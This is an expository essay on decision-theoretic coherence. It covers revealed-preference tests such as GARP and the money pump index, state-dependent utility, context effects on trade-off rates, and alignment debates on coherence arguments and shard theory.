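The gap between the two sides also determines how much the agent loses. In the example the gap is 1 everywhere, and the loop covers 1 unit of x by 2 units of y, so the agent loses 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 units of z. In a loop half as long and half as wide, it would lose a quarter as much, so an experimenter who offers only small trades could easily overlook a large inconsistency.

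With two values, the condition always holds. On a graph of the agent's holdings, its trade-off rate at each point gives the slope of a line along which it is indifferent, and these lines join into curves. If the agent wants more of both goods, every curve slopes downwards, so even trades alone can never bring it back to the same amount of one good with less of the other. Numbering the curves from lowest to highest gives a utility function.

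With three values, the rates at each point define a small tilted plane instead of a line, and the planes need not join up into surfaces. The first agent's trades work like the ramp of a multi-storey car park, where a driver who goes round once ends up directly below where she started. With more than three values, the condition must hold for every three of them. For ten values, this means 36 separate equations, one for each pair among the nine values other than z, and each must hold at every level of holdings.

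Economists have studied this problem since Antonelli's 1886 monograph. Pareto linked the condition to the order in which people consume things. According to *A smooth variant of the Afriat-Varian theorem*, he tried to show that it should always hold, but Slutsky proved in 1915 that it is a necessary condition for utility maximisation, and slight changes in a consumer's spending can violate it. In 1950 Paul Samuelson described a consumer who is indifferent between one bundle of goods and a second, between the second and a third, and between the third and a smaller version of the first. He called such a consumer "easily cheated" because she would accept three trades in a row and end up with less of everything.

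Before the 1870s, economists described consumer choice without assuming that consumers maximise utility. In their account, a consumer attaches a subjective value to each good, given what she currently has, and trades until the ratios of these values match the ratios of the prices. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (Hosoya, 2024) finds that the later theory added two conditions. One is Ville's axiom, which rules out any continuous series of trades that the consumer considers an improvement at every moment but that returns her to where she started. If her trade-off rates vary smoothly enough, Ville's axiom is equivalent to the integrability formula, and both hold exactly when a single utility function yields all the rates.

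Hosoya calls the other condition the weak weak axiom. It requires that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than both of them. An agent with the utility function ½(a² + b²) violates it, because each further unit of a good is worth more to this agent than the last, so it prefers extremes. Suppose it has $2 to spend and each good costs $1. At (1, 1) its trade-off rate matches the prices, so if it traded only until the two matched, it would stop there with a utility of 1. Spending the whole $2 on either good would give it a utility of 2. Its rates come from one utility function, so nobody can money-pump it and it meets the minimal claim, but it can't rely on its current rates to lead it to its best option.

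Hosoya also considers a consumer who knows only her trade-off rates at her current holdings and keeps moving in any direction that seems better. She is guaranteed to settle where her rates match the prices only if both conditions hold. If Ville's axiom fails, she may cycle forever.

With three or more values, Ville's axiom is a strong requirement. Hosoya proves that consistent rates are "nowhere dense" among all possible rates, which implies that an arbitrarily small change can make consistent rates inconsistent. So an agent's rates are unlikely to be exactly consistent unless it derives them from something like a utility function, although the losses from inconsistency may be tiny. Hosoya points out that a strong assumption isn't necessarily wrong. But for an agent with three values, the minimal claim requires more than that its rates contain no cycle at any given moment.

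### Testing a list of choices

Checking the integrability formula requires knowing the agent's rates at every level of holdings, but an observer usually has only a finite list of choices. Economists have developed tests for such lists, mostly using shopping data. If a shopper buys bundle A when bundle B would have cost no more, we can infer that she likes A at least as much as B. If B would have cost less, she must like A better, since otherwise she could have bought B and spent the change on something else she wants. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out cycles of such inferences in which at least one preference is strict.

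Utility maximisers clearly satisfy GARP. Sidney Afriat proved in 1967 that GARP is also sufficient, so any finite list of purchases that satisfies it fits some utility function that increases with every good. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give a short proof. For each purchase t, they look for a number u_t and a positive number λ_t such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

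u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t × (cost of bundle s at the prices of purchase t − amount spent on purchase t).

Here u_t is the utility of the bundle she bought, and λ_t is the marginal utility of money, the extra utility another dollar would have brought her at that purchase. If GARP holds, such numbers exist, and a computer can find them quickly. For any bundle, the right-hand side then gives one estimate of its utility per purchase. Assigning each bundle its lowest estimate gives a utility function that explains all her purchases.

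This function always has non-increasing returns, so no list of purchases that passes the test can prove that the shopper has increasing returns. For example, a shopper who maximises a² + b² spends all her money on the cheaper good, and so does one who maximises a + b. The theorem also assumes that she always wants more of something. Otherwise an observer could explain any purchases by saying that she is indifferent between everything.

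Someone who can buy only whole units may also violate GARP harmlessly. Suppose a shopper has $3 and cares only about the total number of items she gets. On one day good 1 costs $3 and good 2 costs $2, and she buys a unit of good 1. The next day the prices are reversed, and she buys a unit of good 2. Both times she pays $3 when the other good costs $2, but she can afford only one item either way and has no use for the spare dollar. Her choices would be wasteful if she could spend that dollar on something she valued.

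With only two goods, comparing purchases in pairs is enough to check that they are consistent, because any longer cycle of preferences implies a cycle of two. With three or more goods, purchases can pass every pairwise check and still contain a longer cycle. In *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference*, Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019) show that purchases passing only the pairwise test fit a collection of local utility functions, one for each pair of choices, even if no single function fits them all.

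### How large the inconsistency is

GARP only classifies a list as passing or failing, so it doesn't measure how large a violation is. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed measuring a violation by the amount of money someone could extract from it. Suppose a shopper buys 1 apple and 2 oranges when apples cost $1 and oranges $2, and then buys 2 apples and 1 orange when the prices are reversed. She pays $5 each time, although the other bundle would have cost $4. A trader who knew her plans and already had the first bundle could sell it to her for $5 and buy the second for $4. After the prices reversed, he could sell her the second for $5 and buy the first again for $4. He would end up with the same fruit he started with and $2 of the $10 she spent, so the *money pump index* of the cycle is 20%.

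Echenique and colleagues applied the index to two years of grocery purchases by 494 households in an American city, grouped into 26 four-week periods. They found violations in 396 households, but most were small. The average violation was about 6% of spending, or about $12.80 of a typical monthly food budget of $213. All but one of the 396 households also failed the pairwise test. The trader is hypothetical, and nobody took this money. This fits with the fact that Arkes and his colleagues did not find people who had become money pumps, and it suggests that exploiting the average shopper would gain little.

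Even 6% may overstate the inconsistency. The researchers had shelf prices but did not know all the coupon discounts that shoppers got. They estimated the size of this error from the variation in the recorded coupons, and found that it could explain every violation. About 5% of the violations were too large to explain this way only when they assumed errors a fifth as large. But their method tends to find too few significant violations, and it assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a household in every period.

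A list of choices can also pass GARP because the budgets gave it little chance to fail. If one budget lets a shopper buy everything she could have bought with another, her choices from the two can't form a cycle. When Echenique and colleagues simulated households that spent their budgets at random, only three or four out of 494 violated GARP. They see this as a problem with using random choice as the benchmark for irrationality, since random choices can look very much like rational ones. Still, an agent has given little evidence of coherence if it passes a test that random choices nearly always pass.

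Other indices can rank the same violations differently. Afriat's index is the smallest proportion by which budgets must shrink for the cycles to disappear. If a cycle consists of two exact ties and one large waste of money, even a tiny reduction breaks the ties, so the violation counts as negligible. Yet in an example of this kind from Echenique and colleagues, the money pump index can come arbitrarily close to 100%. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency* (2025) also describes a minimum cost index, which measures the lowest cost of breaking every cycle in the data.

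The money pump index is hard to calculate for long lists of purchases. With 26 purchases there are about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so Echenique and colleagues looked only at cycles of up to four purchases. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, estimates the average over cycles of all lengths by sampling. He puts the purchases in a random order, takes every unbroken run of two or more, and makes each run a cycle by linking its last purchase back to its first. He also takes every pair of purchases that are not next to each other, which gives 625 cycles in total for 26 purchases. He repeats this with new random orders, ignores cycles that do not violate GARP, and weights the rest to correct for some lengths coming up more often than others.

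In a small example with three purchases, Kader finds violations of 25%, 12.5% and 20%. The weighted average over all possible orders is 19.2%, the same as the simple average of the three. For the grocery data, the estimate is 6.07% and the average over cycles of up to four is 6.10%, so ignoring longer cycles made little difference. Kader acknowledges that the method could need an impractical number of samples if an agent's only violations were very long cycles, because a random order would rarely contain one.

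### Tests that ask for more than consistency

Some money-pump tests assume that a dollar always has the same worth, which GARP does not require. Consider a shopper who maximises √a + √b, where a is apples and b is oranges. In a poor year she spends $10 on 5 apples and 5 oranges at $1 each. In a rich year she spends $40 on 10 apples and 10 oranges at $2 each. Her purchases satisfy GARP, because she couldn't have afforded the larger bundle in the poor year. But a trader who supplied both bundles could buy the larger one at the poor year's prices and the smaller one at the rich year's prices, paying $20 for each. She spends $50 in total, so he would make $10.

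She would have saved that $10 by doing her heavy buying in the cheap year, but she didn't have the money then. An extra dollar would have brought her about 2.8 times as much utility in the poor year as in the rich one. An observer who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to her will wrongly conclude that her choice was irrational.

Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026), in *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, study the *total money pump*, the most that a trader could make by rearranging all of a shopper's bundles among her purchases, as the trader did with the poor and rich years. They show that it is zero exactly when the purchases fit a *quasilinear* utility function, meaning that she maximises the utility of the goods minus the money she spends. They also show that exactly the same lists of purchases fit an *additive* utility function, meaning that she maximises the sum of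 the utilities of all her purchases within one overall budget.

Additive here means additive across purchases. Our shopper's utility is additive across goods, since she adds √a and √b, but she still fails this test because she has a separate budget each year. Testing for additivity across goods takes another method, and GARP requires neither kind of additivity.

| Test | What the agent must satisfy to pass | Must a dollar always be worth the same? |
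|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons | One utility function if there are two goods, possibly several if there are more | No |
| GARP | One utility function, with any marginal utility of money at each purchase | No |
| Money pump index of zero | The same as GARP | No |
| Total money pump of zero | A quasilinear or additive utility function | Yes |

The two tests differ in whether λ in Afriat's inequalities may vary from purchase to purchase. Sákovics (2012), in *Revealed cardinal preference*, proves that the quasilinear model fits the same purchases as the ordinary one if λ can vary. He argues that λ is roughly constant in the short run, so economists should use the stricter test instead of GARP. That is reasonable for a few weeks of groceries, when a household's income hardly changes. For an agent whose resources change a lot, GARP is the right test of coherence, because a change in what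 the agent can afford may be enough to make it fail the stricter test.

### What coherence leaves open

An agent can pass all these tests with almost any pattern of changing rates. Its returns may diminish, stay constant or increase. With 100 a and 25 b, one b is worth 2 a to an agent with the utility function √a + √b, 1 a if the function is a + b, and a quarter of an a if it is a² + b². Coherence does not require diminishing returns, though they favour a mixture of goods, which matters a great deal once an agent has the power to pursue its values hard.

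One value can also make another more or less worthwhile, as x and y do for the agent that breaks even, provided that the effect goes both ways. In an extreme case, the two are useful only together. Someone with 3 left shoes and 2 right shoes will pay for a right shoe but not a left, and with 2 left and 3 right she will pay only for a left. When she has equal numbers, she has no single trade-off rate, because the worth of one more shoe drops to zero at that point. Dziewulski and colleagues show that such kinks can be the only way to explain a list of purchases, for instance when a shopper buys the same bundle at different prices.

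A value can also saturate, so that beyond some amount, more of it adds nothing. An agent with the utility function b + min(a, 50) will trade b for a one for one until it has 50 a, and then give up no b for more a. The agent is still coherent, and its choices will satisfy GARP as long as it always wants more b.

Finally, an agent may want a particular level of something. Suppose someone wants her room at 20 degrees, and her utility is her money in dollars minus the square of the difference in degrees between the room's temperature and 20. At 17 degrees she will pay up to $5 to make the room one degree warmer, and at 23 degrees she will pay up to $5 to make it one degree cooler. A heating engineer can't profit by warming the room from 17 to 23 degrees and cooling it again. She would pay up to $9 to go from 17 to 20, but he would have to pay her at least $9 to let it go on to 23, and the same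 is true on the way back. Her choices would look dominated to an observer who assumed that she always wants more warmth, since she sometimes pays to have less of it, but not to one who counted closeness to 20 degrees as the thing she values.

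## Trade-off rates that change with circumstances or context

An agent's trade-off rate can differ between two occasions even when its holdings are the same. Someone might pay $20 for an umbrella in a downpour and $5 on a dry day, because the state of the world is different. She might pay $20 in a shop that also stocks a $60 umbrella and only $12 in one that doesn't, because the menu (the set of options on offer) is different. Or she might pay more when the label reads "reduced from $30", even though only the description is different.

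A judge can sort these cases by asking what she ends up with each time. An umbrella keeps her dry when it rains, so she gets something for the extra $15. A menu may change what a choice means or give her new information, but it may do neither. A label showing the old price doesn't change the umbrella, so unless she can infer something about its quality from that price, she is paying different prices for the same thing.

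### When the state of the world differs

Decision theorists call an agent's utility *state-dependent* when the worth of a thing to the agent depends on how the world turns out. The agent values a plan at the sum over all states s of p(s) × u(x, s), where p(s) is the probability the agent gives to s, x is what the plan yields in s, and u(x, s) is the utility of getting x in s.

Such an agent is coherent. We can treat "a dollar if it rains" and "a dollar if it stays dry" as two different goods, which the agent trades by placing bets. The sum is then an ordinary utility function over the two goods, so nobody can money-pump the agent.

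But when an agent's utility depends on the state, her choices between bets don't reveal her beliefs. Suppose Ana thinks the chance of rain is one half, and a dollar is worth twice as much to her in the rain because she will need a taxi. Ben thinks the chance of rain is two thirds, and a dollar is worth the same to him in any weather. A bet that pays a dollars if it rains and b dollars if it doesn't is worth ½ × 2a + ½ × b = a + ½b to Ana, and ⅔a + ⅓b to Ben. Ana's figure is one and a half times Ben's, so they rank all such bets the same way. Each will pay up to about 67 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.

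We could equally describe these bets as those of someone who thinks the chance of rain is 1% and values a dollar 198 times as much in the rain. In general, the ranking of any two bets stays the same if we multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, divide the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one.

Waiting for Ana and Ben to learn something doesn't help either. Suppose they hear a forecast that is twice as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. Ana's odds on rain go from 1:1 to 2:1 and Ben's from 2:1 to 4:1. Both would now give up 4 dry-weather dollars for one rainy-day dollar, up from 2.

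If we assume that a dollar is worth the same in every state, as Ben's is, we can read probabilities off bets. But Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that the probabilities we get depend on which currency we assume has a constant worth. Suppose that a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen tomorrow, and a trader is indifferent between receiving $1 in one case and $1 in the other. An observer who assumes that dollars have a constant worth will conclude that she thinks the two cases equally likely. But she is also indifferent between 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second, so an observer who assumes that yen have a constant worth will conclude that she gives the first case a probability of two thirds. Dollars and yen can't both have a constant worth, since their exchange rate varies, and her bets don't show which of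 them does, if either.

One way to recover the beliefs is to ask about hypothetical choices. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, added to the usual axioms a requirement that an agent's actual preferences be consistent with those it would have under some hypothetical probabilities. Together, these axioms yield both probabilities and state-dependent utilities. We might ask Ana and Ben to bet as though the chance of rain were one half. Ana would still give 2 dry-weather dollars for a rainy-day one, which shows that money is worth twice as much to her in the rain. Since that is also her actual rate, she must think rain and dry weather equally likely. Ben would trade one for one, so his actual rate of 2 must come from his belief that rain is twice as likely as dry weather.

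*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the method does not yield a unique belief, because the hypothetical probability is arbitrary. Suppose we tell Ana to assume that the chance of rain is one half, but she goes on betting as though it were two thirds. Then her hypothetical rate of 2 means that money is worth the same to her in any weather, and her actual rate of 2 means that she believes the chance of rain is two thirds. Her choices are the same whether we read her this way or as accepting the chance of one half.

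The same paper finds that another set of axioms, first designed by Karni and Schmeidler, does give a unique probability. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises their result. The agent ranks ordinary bets and, separately, lotteries whose prizes include the weather, such as a 50% chance of "rain and $10". The two rankings must agree about prizes within any single state. Each state then has only one probability, leaving aside states in which the agent doesn't care what it gets. But nobody can offer Ana a rainy day as a prize, so this method relies on what she says she would choose.

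Ana and Ben are both coherent, so none of this matters for judging coherence, but it does matter to anyone who wants to know what they value. A city that stockpiles vaccine may think an epidemic is likely, or it may think an epidemic is unlikely but a death in one is especially bad. An observer who measures how much money the city will move from ordinary years to epidemic years is measuring the product of how likely the city thinks an epidemic is and how bad it thinks a death in one would be.

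### When the menu differs

In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. Economists often require that an agent who picks an option from a large menu also pick it from any smaller menu that contains it. The guest violates this rule, since she picks the apple when the menu includes a second apple but not when it doesn't.

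Her choices are reasonable, however, because she ranks taking one of several apples above taking nothing, and taking nothing above taking the last apple. Sen concluded that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing what the person is trying to do.

A judge can look for the guest's motive by testing whether she would reverse her choice. Suppose the host puts out two apples, sells her one for 50 cents and then takes the other away. If she minds *taking* the last apple, she has done nothing rude and will keep hers. If she minds *having* the last apple and will pay 50 cents to give it back, the host can put out a second apple and repeat the trades, making a dollar each time.

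Sen also describes someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The longer menu is evidence about her host. Tea with him is less attractive than she thought, so this is a case of learning about the state of the world.

A menu can also change someone's trade-off rate when neither new information nor manners justifies the change. Suppose a cinema-goer would pay $2 more for a large popcorn than for a small one. The cinema then adds a medium that costs almost as much as the large. This makes the large look like a bargain, and she becomes willing to pay $5 more for it than for the small. She has learned nothing about popcorn, and buying the large is no ruder than before. The medium has changed her rate without changing anything she gets, just as a label might.

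### When only the description differs

Suppose an assistant program buys and sells computing time for its user. It will pay up to 3 credits for an hour offered in a table, and it will sell an identical hour for as little as 1 credit to a buyer who writes in prose. A trader can sell it an hour for 3 credits using a table and buy the hour back for 1 using prose. The trader gains 2 credits, and the assistant has the same computing time as before.

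To repeat this, the trader has to switch from table to prose and back. If each switch costs him c credits, he earns 2 − 2c credits a round. He makes 1.2 credits a round if c is 0.4, breaks even if c is 1, and loses 1 credit if c is 1.5. So he can exploit the gap between the two rates only if it is larger than the cost of switching both ways.

Trading costs protect the assistant less if the trader can buy and sell in bulk. If he trades n hours a round and his costs don't depend on the quantity, he earns 2n − 2c credits a round. When c is 1.5, he loses a credit by trading one hour a round but gains a credit by trading two. The assistant is then safe only if something limits the size of its trades, for example if it pays less for each hour the more hours it has.

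The switching cost also protects the assistant only from traders who set out to exploit it. If the assistant comes across both formats in its ordinary work, it may buy an hour offered in a table for 2.9 credits and turn down an hour offered in prose for 1.1 on the same day. It has then spent 1.8 credits more than it needed to. Robert, the hospital administrator, made the same mistake with the price of a life.

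The calculation assumes that the agent gets nothing from holding the good between the two trades. Someone who buys an umbrella for $20 in the rain and sells it for $5 when the sky clears has in effect paid $15 to stay dry. Grace gives a harder case, a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. She says that it isn't incoherent and has no obvious internal pressure to change. That is right if the creature enjoys having red balls on Tuesdays, because it gives up five blue balls a week for that enjoyment. If it gets nothing from them, it buys a red ball for fifteen blue balls each Tuesday, sells it for ten on another day, and loses five blue balls a week. Its trading partner also spends nothing to change the creature's rate, because Tuesday comes every week anyway.

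Grace adds that even a coherent creature of this kind can be wasteful for its owner. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you could have done better together. That gives you a reason to change the AI, even if the AI has no reason to change itself.

If the judge decides that the gap between the assistant's two rates is a fault, it can be repaired in the same way as a cycle. Spreading the error evenly between the rates of 3 and 1 gives √3, or about 1.73, credits an hour in both formats. But if the assistant tends to misread prices in prose, it would do better to trust the rate it uses with tables. The problem is practical, since researchers have measured how wording and setting affect language models' choices.

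### If the context always counts

We can easily defend the assistant by treating "an hour bought from a table" and "an hour bought from prose" as different goods and saying that it prefers the first. Its rates are then consistent. The trader still makes 2 credits a round, but the assistant is now buying something it likes.

Rohin Shah showed that this defence always works. For any agent, however odd its behaviour, we can define a utility function that awards 1 point for each action the agent in fact takes, given its whole history up to that moment, and 0 for any other action. The agent gets a point at every step, so it maximises this function. Grace's example is a creature that just twitches on the ground, which by this argument counts as wanting precisely those twitches.

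The construction must be repaired so that the utility function awards no points once the agent departs from its actual behaviour. Suppose an agent has ten steps and switches itself off at the third, earning 3 points. Under the original function, ignoring the switch would lose the point for step three but could earn seven more if the agent then did what it would normally do, for a total of 9. After the repair, ignoring the switch earns only 2 points. Any behaviour then maximises the utility function built from it.

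If context can always be part of the outcome, the minimal claim excludes nothing. Even the diner and Alice, the fruit trader, count as getting what they wanted. Shah concluded that coherence alone doesn't show that a powerful AI system will pursue goals in any worrying sense, because a twitching robot is coherent too. An argument that it will needs another premise, such as that people will train AI systems to bring about particular results.

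We can't solve the problem by leaving history out of the description of outcomes. Grace imagines an airline that boasts of having money-pumped a customer, who paid to fly to Paris and then paid again to fly home. The customer isn't worried, because she wanted a trip to Paris. If we counted "at home" and "at home after a week in Paris" as the same outcome, every holiday would be a money pump.

Grace's reply, as with the gym-membership bot, is to look inside the agent. Two couples are each sitting in a car parked in their driveway. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The other is stuck because one of them wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars are behaving identically, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settles the argument. This reply works when a judge can see what produces the behaviour, but a judge who can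 see only the behaviour needs some other limit on what counts as an outcome.

### Which differences may count

The philosopher John Broome proposed such a limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He holds that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson's rule for the diner has much the same effect.

In Broome's example, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would choose the mountains over staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle. He can reply that staying at home after turning down the mountains is not the same as staying at home after turning down Rome. On Broome's rule, this reply succeeds only if it is rational to care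 about the difference. If it is reasonable to mind being cowardly, Maurice's preferences do not form a cycle.

The rule gives sensible answers in the other cases. It is reasonable to care about being rude and about staying dry, so the dinner guest's apples are different outcomes, and an umbrella in the rain differs from an umbrella on a dry day. It is hard to see why anyone should care whether the offer of an hour of computing time came in a table, so the assistant is inconsistent. Broome would be harsher than Grace on the creature with its Tuesday balls. Unless something makes red balls better on Tuesdays, he would count a red ball as the same thing on any day, and the creature would be valuing the same thing at two different rates.

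Broome's rule requires more than consistency, because someone has to decide what it is rational to care about. Many philosophers, following David Hume, think reason can't settle that. Broome replies that unless there are some limits on what people can rationally prefer, the demand for consistent preferences is empty. His opponents can respond by accepting that no pattern of choices is irrational. For an AI system, it is even harder to decide what is rational to care about, since a liking for tables might be as real in it as a liking for dry clothes is in us.

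Once we separate "at home after turning down the mountains" from "at home after turning down Rome", some comparisons can also never come up as choices. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between Rome with no mountains on offer and home after turning down the mountains, because any menu that includes the second option must include the mountains. He may have a preference between them, but no behaviour could reveal it, so a judge who wants to know has to ask him.

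### Fixing the outcomes in advance

An observer can specify in advance which outcomes to judge coherence over, instead of asking what the agent may reasonably care about. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, takes this approach. He thinks coherence is about whether we can describe a system as maximising utility over specified things, such as the state of the world at a later date, and he considers it irrelevant that the system always maximises *something*.

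*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* proves a result of this kind for a simple world where the agent's action in each state determines the next state, with no element of chance, and the agent cares only about which final state it reaches. It shows that some policies, meaning rules for what to do in each state at each time, can be optimal only if all final states are equally good. These are exactly the policies whose choices conflict in ways that link all the final states together.

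Suppose a robot can move to any room in a house at every step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If that policy is optimal, the kitchen must be at least as good as the hall, because a robot that starts in the kitchen stays there when it could go to the hall. The hall must also be at least as good as the kitchen, because a robot that starts in the hall stays there too. The same holds for every pair of rooms, so staying put is optimal only for a robot that doesn't care where it ends up. An observer needs to know how the robot would behave from every starting point, because a single run from the kitchen would also fit a robot that prefers the kitchen.

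*Coherence of Caches and Agents*, another of Wentworth's essays, considers an agent that swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie whenever it can. If the agent cares only about what it ends up with, it must value all three equally. But if we also assume that an agent picks at random between options it values equally, then equal value can't explain the swaps either, because this agent always swaps.

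Neither argument involves a trader. An agent that fails the test wastes opportunities to reach the outcome it cares about, whether or not anyone profits. Both results also tolerate small errors, at least informally. If a policy always comes within some small amount ε of the best it could do, it can make conflicting choices between two final states only if the states' values differ by at most about ε. Similarly, in the trader's calculation, a gap between two rates was harmless if it was smaller than the cost of switching.

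The result depends on giving no value to anything before the end. If the robot also minded the effort of moving, staying put could be the best policy. Wentworth accepts that if individual steps can be rewarded in any way, every policy is optimal for some set of rewards. He concludes that coherence is informative mainly about agents that plan for the distant future. The theorem also leaves out uncertainty, and its proof fails if the agent doesn't know which state it is in.

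A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* objects that it assumes most of what it should prove. The usual theorems start from preferences and show that a utility function over outcomes must exist, but this one starts with an agent that already has values over outcomes. The commenter also suspects that people switch between two claims. The first is that we can represent an agent as maximising utility, which hardly anyone disputes. The second is that the agent will look like a maximiser of some limited set of resources in a way that should scare us, which needs its own argument. This criticism is fair against anyone who takes the theorem to show that AI systems will care about the distant future, but it doesn't affect someone who only wants to know whether a given system is wasting a given resource.

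A bigger problem is that agents may care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself. A comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also to always act with honour and integrity. If we list only Bob's final bank balance, every honest act that costs him money looks like a mistake, even though he never set out to maximise that balance. So the observer has to choose the list carefully, because a poor one will make the agent appear to have faults it doesn't have.

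We can use Broome's rule to judge whether an agent has a good excuse, and Wentworth's method to measure how well it pursues the things on a particular list. For the assistant, the list could be its user's credits and computing hours. On that list it wastes up to 2 credits an hour, even if it sincerely likes tables, because its user isn't paying it to satisfy that preference.

Another way to stop observers from inventing excuses for any behavior is to ask whether the excuses help predict it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, compares two computer programs that predict a twitching robot. One works out the consequences of every possible twitch and applies a utility function that rewards whatever actually happens. The other repeatedly prints "it twitches again". The first program is longer and no more accurate, so the utility function doesn't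 improve the prediction.

The twitching robot fails this test, but the assistant would pass it, because "It values hours three times as highly when it sees them in a table" is a short rule that predicts what the assistant will pay for new offers. So a short, accurate description can include a bias, and deciding whether something is a bias or a value still requires a judgement like Broome's, or a list of the user's interests.

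### Would context-dependent values survive reflection?

Some researchers think that even the most basic values of real minds depend on context. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's *shard theory* describes a mind's values as a collection of learned influences, or shards, each of which becomes active in situations like the ones in which it formed. A person's liking for dogs strongly influences her choices in a park and weakly influences them in a bank. On this view, the weights behind her choices change with the setting, and no fixed set of weights underlies them.

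*Contra "Strong Coherence"*, a blog post that draws on shard theory, argues that AI safety researchers have concentrated on the wrong kind of agent. It defines a *strongly coherent* system, roughly, as one whose choices maximise the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. It contrasts this with a view of values as "contextual influences on decision making". It claims that humans and other animals are not strongly coherent and that deep learning is unlikely to produce systems that are. As evidence, it points out that evolution selected for one result but produced creatures with many values. Fear, play and friendship helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, yet people and other mammals value these things for their own sake.

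That evidence shows that a selection process needn't produce a creature that cares only about what the process selected for. It is weaker evidence about whether the creature's values are coherent, since someone who values both play and friendship can still trade them off at a consistent rate. The post describes its claims as low-confidence speculation and calls for experiments on which training environments produce coherence and whether systems become more coherent as they grow.

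Turner himself gives a reason to expect some convergence. An agent might have one shard that cares about dogs and another that cares about diamonds. The dog shard makes it daydream about dogs at work, so it earns less and ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds. If the agent can see the problem and change itself, both shards have a reason to agree on a way of deciding that stops them from undercutting each other.

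Suppose the agent trades 3 diamonds for a dog at the kennel and sells a dog for 1 diamond at the jeweller's. Each time it buys a dog and then sells it, it loses 2 diamonds and has no more dogs than before, just as the assistant lost credits. Any single rate between 1 and 3 would end the loss, but the shards will favour different rates, because a rate near 3 leads to more dogs and a rate near 1 leads to more diamonds. The agent could also make a smaller change, such as resolving never to sell a dog at the jeweller's, and keep its other habits.

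Turner accepts that many agents of this kind would end up maximising some utility function, but considers this a mild claim. In a remark that *Contra "Strong Coherence"* quotes, he calls utility "a measuring stick", useful because it keeps the shards from throwing away dogs and diamonds. The agent wouldn't have to use the same function in every situation. He expects it to become coherent mostly in situations it thinks it will meet, since working out what to do in bizarre ones would waste effort.

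The two sides agree that agents tend to avoid choices that are worse by all of their own values. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* says so explicitly, and adds that this pressure acts on changeable values without replacing them with a fixed ranking. The two sides disagree about where the pressure leads. People who expect one utility function assume that dogs and diamonds matter to the agent in the same way wherever it is, that it can foresee the waste, and that it can easily change itself. They can also argue that cooperating parts will get more done than conflicting ones, and so will gradually take over. Grace makes a related comparison with two people who want to go to different places and keep taking turns at the wheel, and so cover less distance than either would alone.

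People who expect values to stay contextual assume that the weights really vary with the setting, so that no stable group of shards exists to take over. They may also ask whether you would take a pill that made you maximise one fixed utility function. They expect you to refuse, because any function someone could write down would leave out much of what you care about. Refusing is reasonable if the function is crude, but less obviously so if the function includes everything you care about, with the settings in which you care about it, and the pill only stops you from paying 3 diamonds for a dog that you will sell for 1.

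Strong coherence requires one fixed utility function over states of the world, while the minimal claim requires only that one utility function could yield the agent's trade-off rates. That function can assign dogs more value in some settings if the agent has a reason to value them more there, as we have a reason to value umbrellas more in the rain. But if the agent gains nothing by moving a dog from the kennel to the jeweller's, it would need to value the dog equally in both places.

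But the reply to shard theory has a gap too, because the rates an agent settles on may depend on which shards are most active where it reflects. It may settle on 3 diamonds for a dog at the kennel and on 1 at the jeweller's. Either rate would stop the waste, and the agent would have no inconsistency left from which to learn that it had chosen in the wrong place.

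## When an agent has no exact trade-off rate

The agents discussed so far could name a rate for any pair of values, even if the rate changed with their holdings or the setting. People often refuse to name one. The hospital administrator Robert comes from an experiment on this refusal, which Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) report in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They call a value *sacred* if a community treats it as infinitely important, so that even comparing it with ordinary goods seems wrong. A *taboo trade-off* sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as a life against money, while a *tragic trade-off* is between two sacred values, such as the lives of two children.

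Each of the 228 participants read one of eight versions of Robert's dilemma. In the taboo versions, he could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on things like equipment and doctors' salaries. In the tragic versions, he had one liver for two sick boys. The versions also differed in what he chose and in whether he decided quickly or after long thought. The researchers combined several of the participants' ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7.

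Outrage was highest, at 5.71, when Robert thought for a long time and then spent the money on the hospital. When he saved Johnny, it was 1.51 if he decided quickly and 3.43 if he deliberated, although the boy got his liver either way. In the tragic versions, outrage was lower after long thought (3.18) than after a quick decision (4.37). So participants objected to the weighing itself, but only when money was on one side. According to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, most subjects got angry at Robert for even considering the question. That slightly overstates the result, since 3.43 is below the middle of the scale.

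In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student activists about buying and selling things such as votes, body organs and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly minded, so communities disagree about which trades are taboo.

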